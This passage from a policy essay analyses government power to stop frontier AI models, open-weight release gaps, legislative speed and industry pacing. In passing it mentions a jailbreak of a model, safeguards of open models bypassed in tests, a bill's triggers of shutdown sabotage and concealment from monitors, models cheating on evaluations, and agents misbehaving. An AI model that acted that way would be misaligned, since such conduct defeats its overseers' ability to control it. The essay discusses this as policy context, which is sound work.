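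Lieu presents the bill as a response to Washington's use in June of "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". But the bill probably would not have covered the Fable 5 jailbreak. It covers sabotage of a shutdown, unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitor, and loss of control. Amazon's researchers persuaded the model to do what they asked, which is none of these, and the bill excludes structured testing. The Secretary would also have to wait for an incident to occur, even if a known weakness could lead to a disaster.

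The trigger is otherwise very broad. A model that hid a single action from a monitor in ordinary use would qualify, even if it did no harm. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could go to the appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the court would have no deadline for deciding.

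The maximum penalty for defying an order is $20 million a day. The company in the earlier example, which has revenue of $82 million a day, could lose less by paying the penalty than by withdrawing a model that earns a little over a quarter of its revenue. The Attorney General could also ask a court to make the company comply, which is probably the more serious threat.

### How much proof an emergency order needs

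The right standard of proof depends on what a shutdown costs and what it might prevent. Suppose a shutdown would cost users and the developer $100 million a day and would prevent a possible attack that would do $50 billion in damage. It is worth ordering if the probability of the attack, p, multiplied by the damage, H, exceeds the cost, C:

p × H > C, so p > C ÷ H

Five days would cost $500 million, so a 1% chance of the attack would justify them. Sixty days would cost $6 billion and require a 12% chance. If the attack would do only $600 million in damage, even five days would require a chance above 83%.

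Officials can't measure these quantities precisely, but the calculation shows why a single standard of evidence doesn't suit every order. Weak evidence of a terrible danger can justify a short shutdown, but an order lasting months needs much better evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act requires proportionate action but does not require stronger proof as an order continues.

The government's power to stop a model depends as much on what officials must prove as on how certain they must be. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes a test of what a model adds to existing tools from a test of whether it has a dangerous ability at all. The first would limit orders to unusual models but requires the government to know what every rival model can do. The second is easier to apply and could cover nearly every frontier model, which gives officials more freedom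 to choose which one to stop.

A better law could let an agency act quickly by ordering a shutdown of up to seven days, after recording its evidence and explaining why a milder step would not work. The order would then lapse unless the agency convinced a judge to extend it, with an independent assessor's report on what the model adds to tools that attackers already have. The law would also have to bar the agency from using the same evidence twice, so that officials could not get around the limit by issuing a fresh order every week.

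## Models that an order cannot reach

A stop order works only if officials know about the model and can compel someone who can switch it off. Nobody can switch off weights that strangers have already copied. A service hosted abroad is under another government's authority, and officials may never hear of a model that a company uses only internally.

### Weights that people have already copied

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within five hours of Lutnick's letter. If the company had published the weights on June 9, the letter would not have removed the copies people already had. If 10,000 people had downloaded the model in those three days and 99% of them deleted it when asked, 100 copies would remain, and any of their owners could post the file again.

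A developer also cannot repair a published model the way Anthropic repaired Fable 5. It can release a safer version, but nobody has to switch, and someone who wants help with an attack has a reason to keep the old one. The original safeguards may be weak too. In tests done for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai between 64% and 100% of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the nonprofit SaferAI also found weak safeguards in the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

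### How far open models trail closed ones

In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, on a broad index of benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to do so, 93 days before December 3.

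Open-weight models were further behind closed models in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as closed models had been six to seven months before October. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores on this index come from only a few tests.

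The two figures cover different skills, and Epoch AI produced its estimate before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Both also include the time since the open model came out, so they grow daily until a better open model appears. To judge what an order can achieve, officials need the gap on the day the weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap in general ability was 64 days on that measure. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so its gap in hacking ability was four to five months.

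UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. The institute ran both models on three simulated networks and found them about equally capable, though neither completed the institute's hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days later, on November 4.

| Measurement | Open model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap when the weights came out | Gap when measured |
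|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Hacking, Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 4 to 5 months | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking, UK AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months | About 6 months |

These gaps vary widely between models. Raschka calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. For hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute thinks the gap has stayed about the same since then.

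### How much time an order can buy

Withholding a closed model delays general access to its abilities only until somebody publishes an open model that matches it. If open weights follow a closed release by L days, and the order comes s days after that release, the longest possible delay is:

delay = L − s

If officials lift an order before a comparable model is available, the order delays access to the capability only for the days it was in force. The June order came three days after the release and lasted 18 days. Even a permanent ban would have delayed access for only about 145 days, until Kimi K3.1 Pro offered similar hacking ability to anyone.

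| When the order comes | Longest delay in general ability, if L is 64 days | Longest delay in hacking ability, if L is 148 days |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 64 days | 148 days |
| 3 days after release | 61 days | 145 days |
| 60 days after release | 4 days | 88 days |
| 100 days after release | None | 48 days |

This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- No other company releases an equally capable closed model first. By October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 171 on Epoch AI's hacking index, above the 165 of Claude Mythos Preview from April.
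- The benchmarks measure the ability that worries officials. A model can match another's average score and still be much worse at the one task that matters.
- The order does not slow the open developer down. If that developer was training on the closed model's answers, cutting off access could make the gap longer.
- People who want the ability can run the open model. The largest ones need expensive servers, which most people would have to rent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips catch up with the frontier within a year.

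The limit on the delay also affects how much evidence an order needs. In the earlier calculation, a shutdown was justified if the chance of an attack, multiplied by the damage, exceeded the shutdown's cost. But a shutdown that only delays access can prevent an attack only if the attack would have happened before open models caught up, or if defenders use the time to block it. Officials should therefore count only the chance of those attacks, which makes a long shutdown harder to justify.

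A long order can also push users towards less safe models. Fable 5 came with safeguards and a company that watched for misuse, but a customer who switches to a downloaded model may have neither.

### Services hosted abroad

A government has to act indirectly against a model on foreign servers. It can bar its own agencies from using the service, tell app stores and internet providers to block it, and forbid local companies from paying for it. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. But people can get around a network block with software that hides their location. An order against DeepSeek's chatbot also does not affect the weights DeepSeek has published.

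A government has more influence over foreign developers if it controls access to a large market. The European Commission can fine a foreign company based on its worldwide turnover. This matters to OpenAI, which wants to keep selling in Europe, but much less to a developer with no European customers or assets. The US government can threaten a foreign company's supply of chips, but few other governments have comparable power.

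For most countries, the leading American models are foreign services. In June, Britain could not stop or restart Fable 5 for its hospitals. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that the suspension gave other countries a strong reason to develop frontier models or turn to less restrictive partners.

Governments' actions that summer give this argument only mixed support. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. But China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, so the suspension cannot be the main cause. Ten new partners, including the EU and Germany, also joined Pax Silica, the American initiative on chip and AI supply chains, at a summit on June 25 and 26, while Fable 5 was still offline.

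A national model is also hard to build. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. All other countries share the remaining 10% or so. A government that cannot afford to build a frontier model can download one and run it on local servers. Safety officials worry that such a release cannot be reversed, but that government benefits because neither the United States nor China can switch its model off.

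### Models used only inside the company

An order could stop a model that an American developer uses internally, because the weights are on servers within reach of American law. But authorities would first have to find out that there is something to stop. The Medicare breach involved such a model, and no authority knew about it until OpenAI reported it.

| Rules | What they require for internal use |
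|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must cover it in their safety frameworks and send the state confidential summaries of catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incident reports must state whether the company was using the model internally |
| EU AI Act | Providers must reduce risks from developing models with systemic risk, but a model that a company never sells may fall outside the Act |
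| US framework under the June 2 order | Voluntary review, with limits on employees' access while it lasts |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Nothing, if the company does not offer the model to the public |

None of these rules gives officials clear power to stop internal use. The Commission can keep a dangerous model off the market, but that does not help if the company has no plans to sell it. Lutnick's letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but American staff could legally have kept working with both models.

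Internal use matters more when developers hold stronger models than they sell. Raschka notes that developers may have reached today's open-weight scores with private models well before any public release. Suppose a company uses a model internally for 90 days before releasing it, and an open model matches it 64 days after the release. An authority that hears about the model when internal use starts has 154 days to warn defenders, instead of the 64 it would have if it heard only at release. During the 90 days of internal use, the model may also be writing code, running experiments or helping to train its successor, with only the company's staff to notice if something goes wrong.

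Requiring companies to notify the authority when they start using a model internally would therefore help even if officials could not veto that use. Officials would need to know the model's measured abilities, how many staff and agents use it, and which systems it can reach. Companies would worry about leaks of their most valuable secrets, so the authority would have to limit who could read the notices. It would also need auditors to check that companies were sending them.

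### Testing and preparation before the gap closes

Anyone testing an open-weight model before release would have to test it with its safeguards removed, because users can remove them later, and also try fine-tuning it on dangerous tasks. American officials have largely tested open models only after release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, weeks after the model became available for anyone to download.

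Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November, which happened to leave more time to examine the model. A rule could require a similar interval for every frontier open-weight model, so that testers and outside researchers could examine it while the developer could still switch it off. The developer's home government would have to enforce the rule, and for the leading open models that is the Chinese government.

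Governments could also put duties on the companies that distribute and run the models. Hosting sites could be required to hold back a frontier model's weights until testing is finished. Cloud companies could be required to keep safeguards on any open model they offer, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if ordered. These duties would affect many casual users, since the largest models are hard to run at home. They would be less effective against a careful attacker who rents computers and installs the model privately. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn a published security fix into a working attack for about $1,000 of computing, and a cloud company would be unlikely to notice a charge of that size.

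The same experiment suggests that defenders should use the gap to get updates to users faster, which may now be as valuable as finding more flaws. Software makers often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this for six releases of Firefox. Fixes for the flaws that Anthropic's partners found through Project Glasswing also protect people only after they install them.

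*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a June call to action from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren reads it as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users, and he agrees with the agencies. He is probably right over a span of a few years. But a great deal of software can be updated in five months, so a temporary restriction still has some value if defenders have access and use it.

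### The case for leaving open models alone

Supporters of open models object that a testing requirement would make people ask permission for work that threatens nobody. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market for such tools. In East Africa, farmers diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. These are good reasons to reject a general ban, but such models are far too small to count as frontier models, so a rule with a sensible threshold would not cover them.

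The objection is stronger for large models, which hospitals and security researchers may have good reasons to run themselves. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that even GLM-5.3 can help defenders. A 30-day wait before publication would only delay these benefits, whereas a ban would end them.

American restrictions could also leave the open-weight market to Chinese developers. On December 3 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, about three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the US government banned open weights, Ergo would disappear from official sites, but Kimi would remain available from Chinese ones. According to Mozilla, the government debated a ban in the summer and decided against it.

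### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for the two governments' first dialogue on AI since Trump returned to office. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the commitments that both governments published, in nearly identical words, after Xi's state visit in September. The governments said they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

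CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The published commitments commit the two governments to talking but don't limit what either country's developers may build or release. They also don't define what counts as an incident or specify how soon either side must report one to the other. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington would have a channel for reporting it but no stated deadline.

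The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Most of what is publicly known about AI at that meeting comes from officials' remarks:

| Subject | Who described it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, September | Written |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Written |
| Guardrails for AI | Trump, November | Spoken, without details |
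| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, November | Spoken, in a television interview |

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presented the guardrails as an agreement. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised the leaders' differences. Both could be accurate if Trump would accept a few limits shared with China but reject worldwide rules.

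Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC the day after the meeting that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not affect which models companies publish.

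An agreement on open weights could start with a fixed wait between a frontier model's launch as an online service and the publication of its weights. Each government could test the other country's models during the wait. China may be reluctant, because free models spread its technology abroad, and American developers would object if their Chinese competitors got exemptions. But this would be one of the easier AI agreements to verify, since a developer cannot publish weights to the world in secret.

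## Keeping rules in step with faster AI progress

Models keep improving while officials test them, draft rules and pass laws. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated for METR that the length of the software tasks frontier models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). That rate gives a rough idea of how much models improve during each kind of government procedure.

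### How far models advance during a procedure

METR's measure is called the time horizon. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. If it doubles every 3.6 months, its growth over t months is:

growth = 2^(t ÷ 3.6)

The longest horizon METR found for a public model in November was 27 hours. The last column shows what that would become if the trend held.

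| Procedure | Length | Growth | New horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review under the June 2 order | 30 days | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| Drafting the framework for those reviews | 60 days | 1.5 times | 39 hours |
| A fast state law | 1 year | 10 times | 270 hours, or about seven working weeks |
| A typical federal or EU law | 2 years | 100 times | 2,700 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work |

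The amount of work AI models can do on their own grows little during a month of testing. Legislation is the problem because it takes much longer. A bill written for models that can do a few days' work may take effect when models can do a year's work.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks behind these figures come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a computer can usually check the result. METR pays people to do each task, records how often a model succeeds, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people take. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task is, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The people METR pays start without any background on the project, as a new employee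 would, so someone who knew the code might need much less than 27 hours.

Models do worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The time horizon is therefore a better guide to how well models can hack, where an attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, than to how well they can plan a business. A 50% success rate is also more useful to an attacker who can try again than to a hospital.

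The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. With a doubling time within 10% of 3.6 months, horizons would grow 8 to 13 times in a year and 67 to 170 times in two. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current rate, so it hardly affects the case for faster rules.

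A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI models can complete may not represent the same advance next year as it did last year. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A more serious objection comes from companies' records of their own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that extrapolations of METR's chart at 80% reliability gave horizons 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on real internal tasks, and 41 times longer than those Google measured. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 equals about 18 months of progress. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If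 this slower growth continues, the table exaggerates how quickly models will become able to do messy work without help.

Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she thought her forecast was much too conservative. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argued that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet. An authority can reasonably plan for tenfold growth over the next year, but should not base a law on the figure of hundredfold growth over two years.

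### How long the rules have taken

| Rule | Start | Effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement, August 2026 | 5 years and 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill introduced, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| Framework for voluntary reviews | Order signed, June 2, 2026 | Presented to companies, August 4 | 2 months |
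| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's call to the Treasury, June 11, 2026 | June 12 | 1 day |

METR earlier estimated that AI models' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete, double every seven months. Even at that rate, horizons would have grown about 500 times between the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and the start of enforcement. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so if the EU had passed the law faster, it would not have covered the models now causing most concern. Part of the remaining delay was deliberate, because the EU gave companies a year to prepare between the start of their duties and the start of enforcement.

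California's figure of 12 months understates how long the process took, because legislators had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed. The two fastest measures in the table did not go through a legislature. One is voluntary, and the other rested on doubtful legal authority.

### Why authorities fall behind

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who takes a day to say hello. Lawmakers are slow partly for a good reason, which is that hearings, public comments and votes let the people a rule would affect point out mistakes. A faster procedure would not help much if the officials using it knew too little about AI.

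Governments depend on companies for most of what they know about advanced AI models. California's lawmakers had no way to see that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below their compute threshold until Anthropic said so in December. The delay came from this lack of information, so amending the law faster would not have shortened it. If the law had required companies to report each model's training compute and test results, lawmakers would have learned of the gap from the first model below the threshold.

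Agencies also lack people and computing power. CAISI, the US testing body, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April its new director lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. A government loan brings this year's funding to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. OpenAI has been spending over $500,000 a day to search its logs for misbehaving agents, and CAISI's funding for this year would pay for about a month of that.

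UK AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. The safety unit of the EU's AI Office has just over 40 staff.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do what the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. In July Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed an amendment to raise its funding to $100 million. FedScoop reported that he withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need, although Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported it. That uncertainty is a weak reason to leave the agency at its present size, because both figures are more than five times its budget.

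Tests also go out of date, because a test that nearly every new model passes does not distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Claude Opus 4.6 came so close to the top of METR's old task set that the 95% confidence interval for its 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since warned that results above 16 hours on that set are unreliable, and it used longer tasks for its November estimate.

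Longer tasks are expensive to build because a testing body has to pay experts to time them, and each attempt at a 160-hour task takes a month of work. At $100 an hour and three attempts per task, 100 such tasks would cost $4.8 million, about a third of CAISI's funding this year. At the current rate, models would go from a 16-hour horizon to 160 hours in a year, and the testers would then need harder tasks again.

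Testing takes time and money too. METR needs one to two weeks per model, partly because staff check whether the model cheated. UK AISI warned in July that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability, because models often do better with more computing power (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An underfunded agency may therefore produce late and falsely reassuring results.

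### Ways to keep rules current

Legislators can set a general duty and let an agency write the details. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's compute threshold this way, and New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules under the RAISE Act. The approach works only if the agency has enough experts, and agencies have slow procedures of their own, even for non-binding guidance. NIST, CAISI's parent body, is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft of such guidance about measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, American judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress has to state plainly what it is delegating.

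A threshold can also update automatically. The abandoned Diffusion Rule partly did this by exempting closed models less capable than the best open-weight one, so the threshold rose without a vote whenever a better open model appeared. But a threshold that follows the frontier measures a model's rank, which can fall while its dangers stay the same. For example, a rule might cover every model with a horizon at least a quarter as long as the leader's. At the current rate the leader's horizon quadruples in 7.2 months, so January's most capable model would leave the list by August even though its hacking skills had not changed. Lawmakers could prevent this by adding a fixed minimum, above which a model stays covered whatever its rank, but they would still need a test that did not go out of date.

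An expiry date forces legislators to review a law and makes it easier to accept a rule that may prove wrong. But legislators may also let a useful law lapse through neglect, or use its renewal to bargain over other issues. Congress let a 2015 law expire at the end of September 2025 that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks, then revived it that November for a few months. A company that expects an AI law to lapse may also delay spending money to comply with it.

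Outside examiners with standing access, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, can start work on a new model during training instead of waiting for its release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed requiring every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. This is the best remedy for officials' dependence on company information, but examiners can know about a danger and have no power to act on it.

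Officials can always fall back on an order against a particular model, as the Commerce Department did in June. It is the only option on this list that works within a day. But other developers learned little from the June order about what would prompt another, so they could not adjust their behaviour in advance.

Duties to give examiners access, keep logs and report serious incidents will probably go out of date slowly, because they make sense whatever a model can do. A compute threshold or a list of dangerous abilities can go out of date within months. Lawmakers would do well to put the duties in the statute and leave the thresholds and lists to an agency that must review them every few months and has the staff to do so.

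### Slowing the companies down

The gap would also shrink if companies developed models more slowly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when AI above a given level of ability is developed in a country or worldwide. Amodei endorsed the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), writing that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up with capabilities.

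A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two rivals each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so both race and get 2 each. A guaranteed penalty of more than 2 for racing would make slowing down the better choice in both cases.

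Penalizing AI companies for racing requires someone who can detect it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and that temporary slowdowns by single companies were only a first step.

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, because companies copy safety practices that help a rival recruit. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because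 leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run will make little difference to when dangerous abilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts the median delay to their arrival at 2 to 3 days, which he considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. On METR's trend, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks but by less than 2% in three days.

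Amodei and Lifland are measuring different effects of the delay. Six weeks can be a serious setback for a company in a close race and still hardly change the date that worries forecasters. The delay may also achieve its stated purpose, since it gives Anthropic six more weeks to improve its security before there are new model weights to steal, but it is too short to help legislators.

Anthropic also promised a waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggested that a law set the wait at 60 to 90 days. Lifland's model shows how much more this would do:

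| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that developers apply the wait throughout the period of fastest progress. Lifland also assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and covered even small improvements. Two months would be enough time for a 30-day government test and some repairs, but much too little to pass a new law.

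In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. Amodei calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The disagreement is largely about how long it will take to learn to build very capable AI safely. Lifland expects it to take many years. If he is right, a delay of a few months is of little use.

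OpenAI made a related proposal on the day of Amodei's announcement. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested perplexity as the measure, which tracks how well a model predicts text and is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. With common limits, no developer would have to slow down alone, but competitors would have to agree on them.

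### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to such an agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

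The subscribers have to show that the companies had an agreement. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without facts that suggest they coordinated it. The companies' later conduct helps them, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month that Anthropic was holding back its training run. Companies may also jointly ask the government for restrictions, even ones that would reduce competition, so a joint call for legislation is fairly safe.

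OpenAI's common limits would carry more antitrust risk if companies adopted them privately, and good intentions might not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. A developer could argue that its case is different because the limits set a safety standard and leave companies free to compete within it, but a court might not agree.

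Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department already offers guidance by letter, telling companies whether it would currently challenge a plan they describe. Such a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers. If Congress set the limits by law, companies would be obeying Congress rather than an agreement among themselves, which would remove most of the legal risk but bring back the delays of legislation.

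### Whether early rules lock in mistakes

Opponents of early regulation argue that a bad rule is hard to remove. Companies build their procedures around it, firms that can afford to comply gain an advantage over those that can't, and officials defend the system they run. Lawmakers in three jurisdictions adopted compute thresholds shortly before training compute stopped closely tracking models' ability, which supports this argument. The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after the government announced it would not enforce the rule.

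Other rules have been easier to change. New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, and the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems when companies and officials were not ready. A poorly chosen threshold in a disclosure law also does limited damage before it is corrected, since companies publish some unnecessary documents or an important model goes unreported until someone notices.

Waiting can lock in mistakes too. A later law cannot recall model weights that a company has already published, and officials who have never received an incident report will struggle to decide what one should contain. The argument against early rules is strongest for licences and bans on particular designs, which can prevent useful work without anyone knowing what was lost. It is much weaker for rules on reporting and access, because these give lawmakers the evidence they need to correct the other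 rules.
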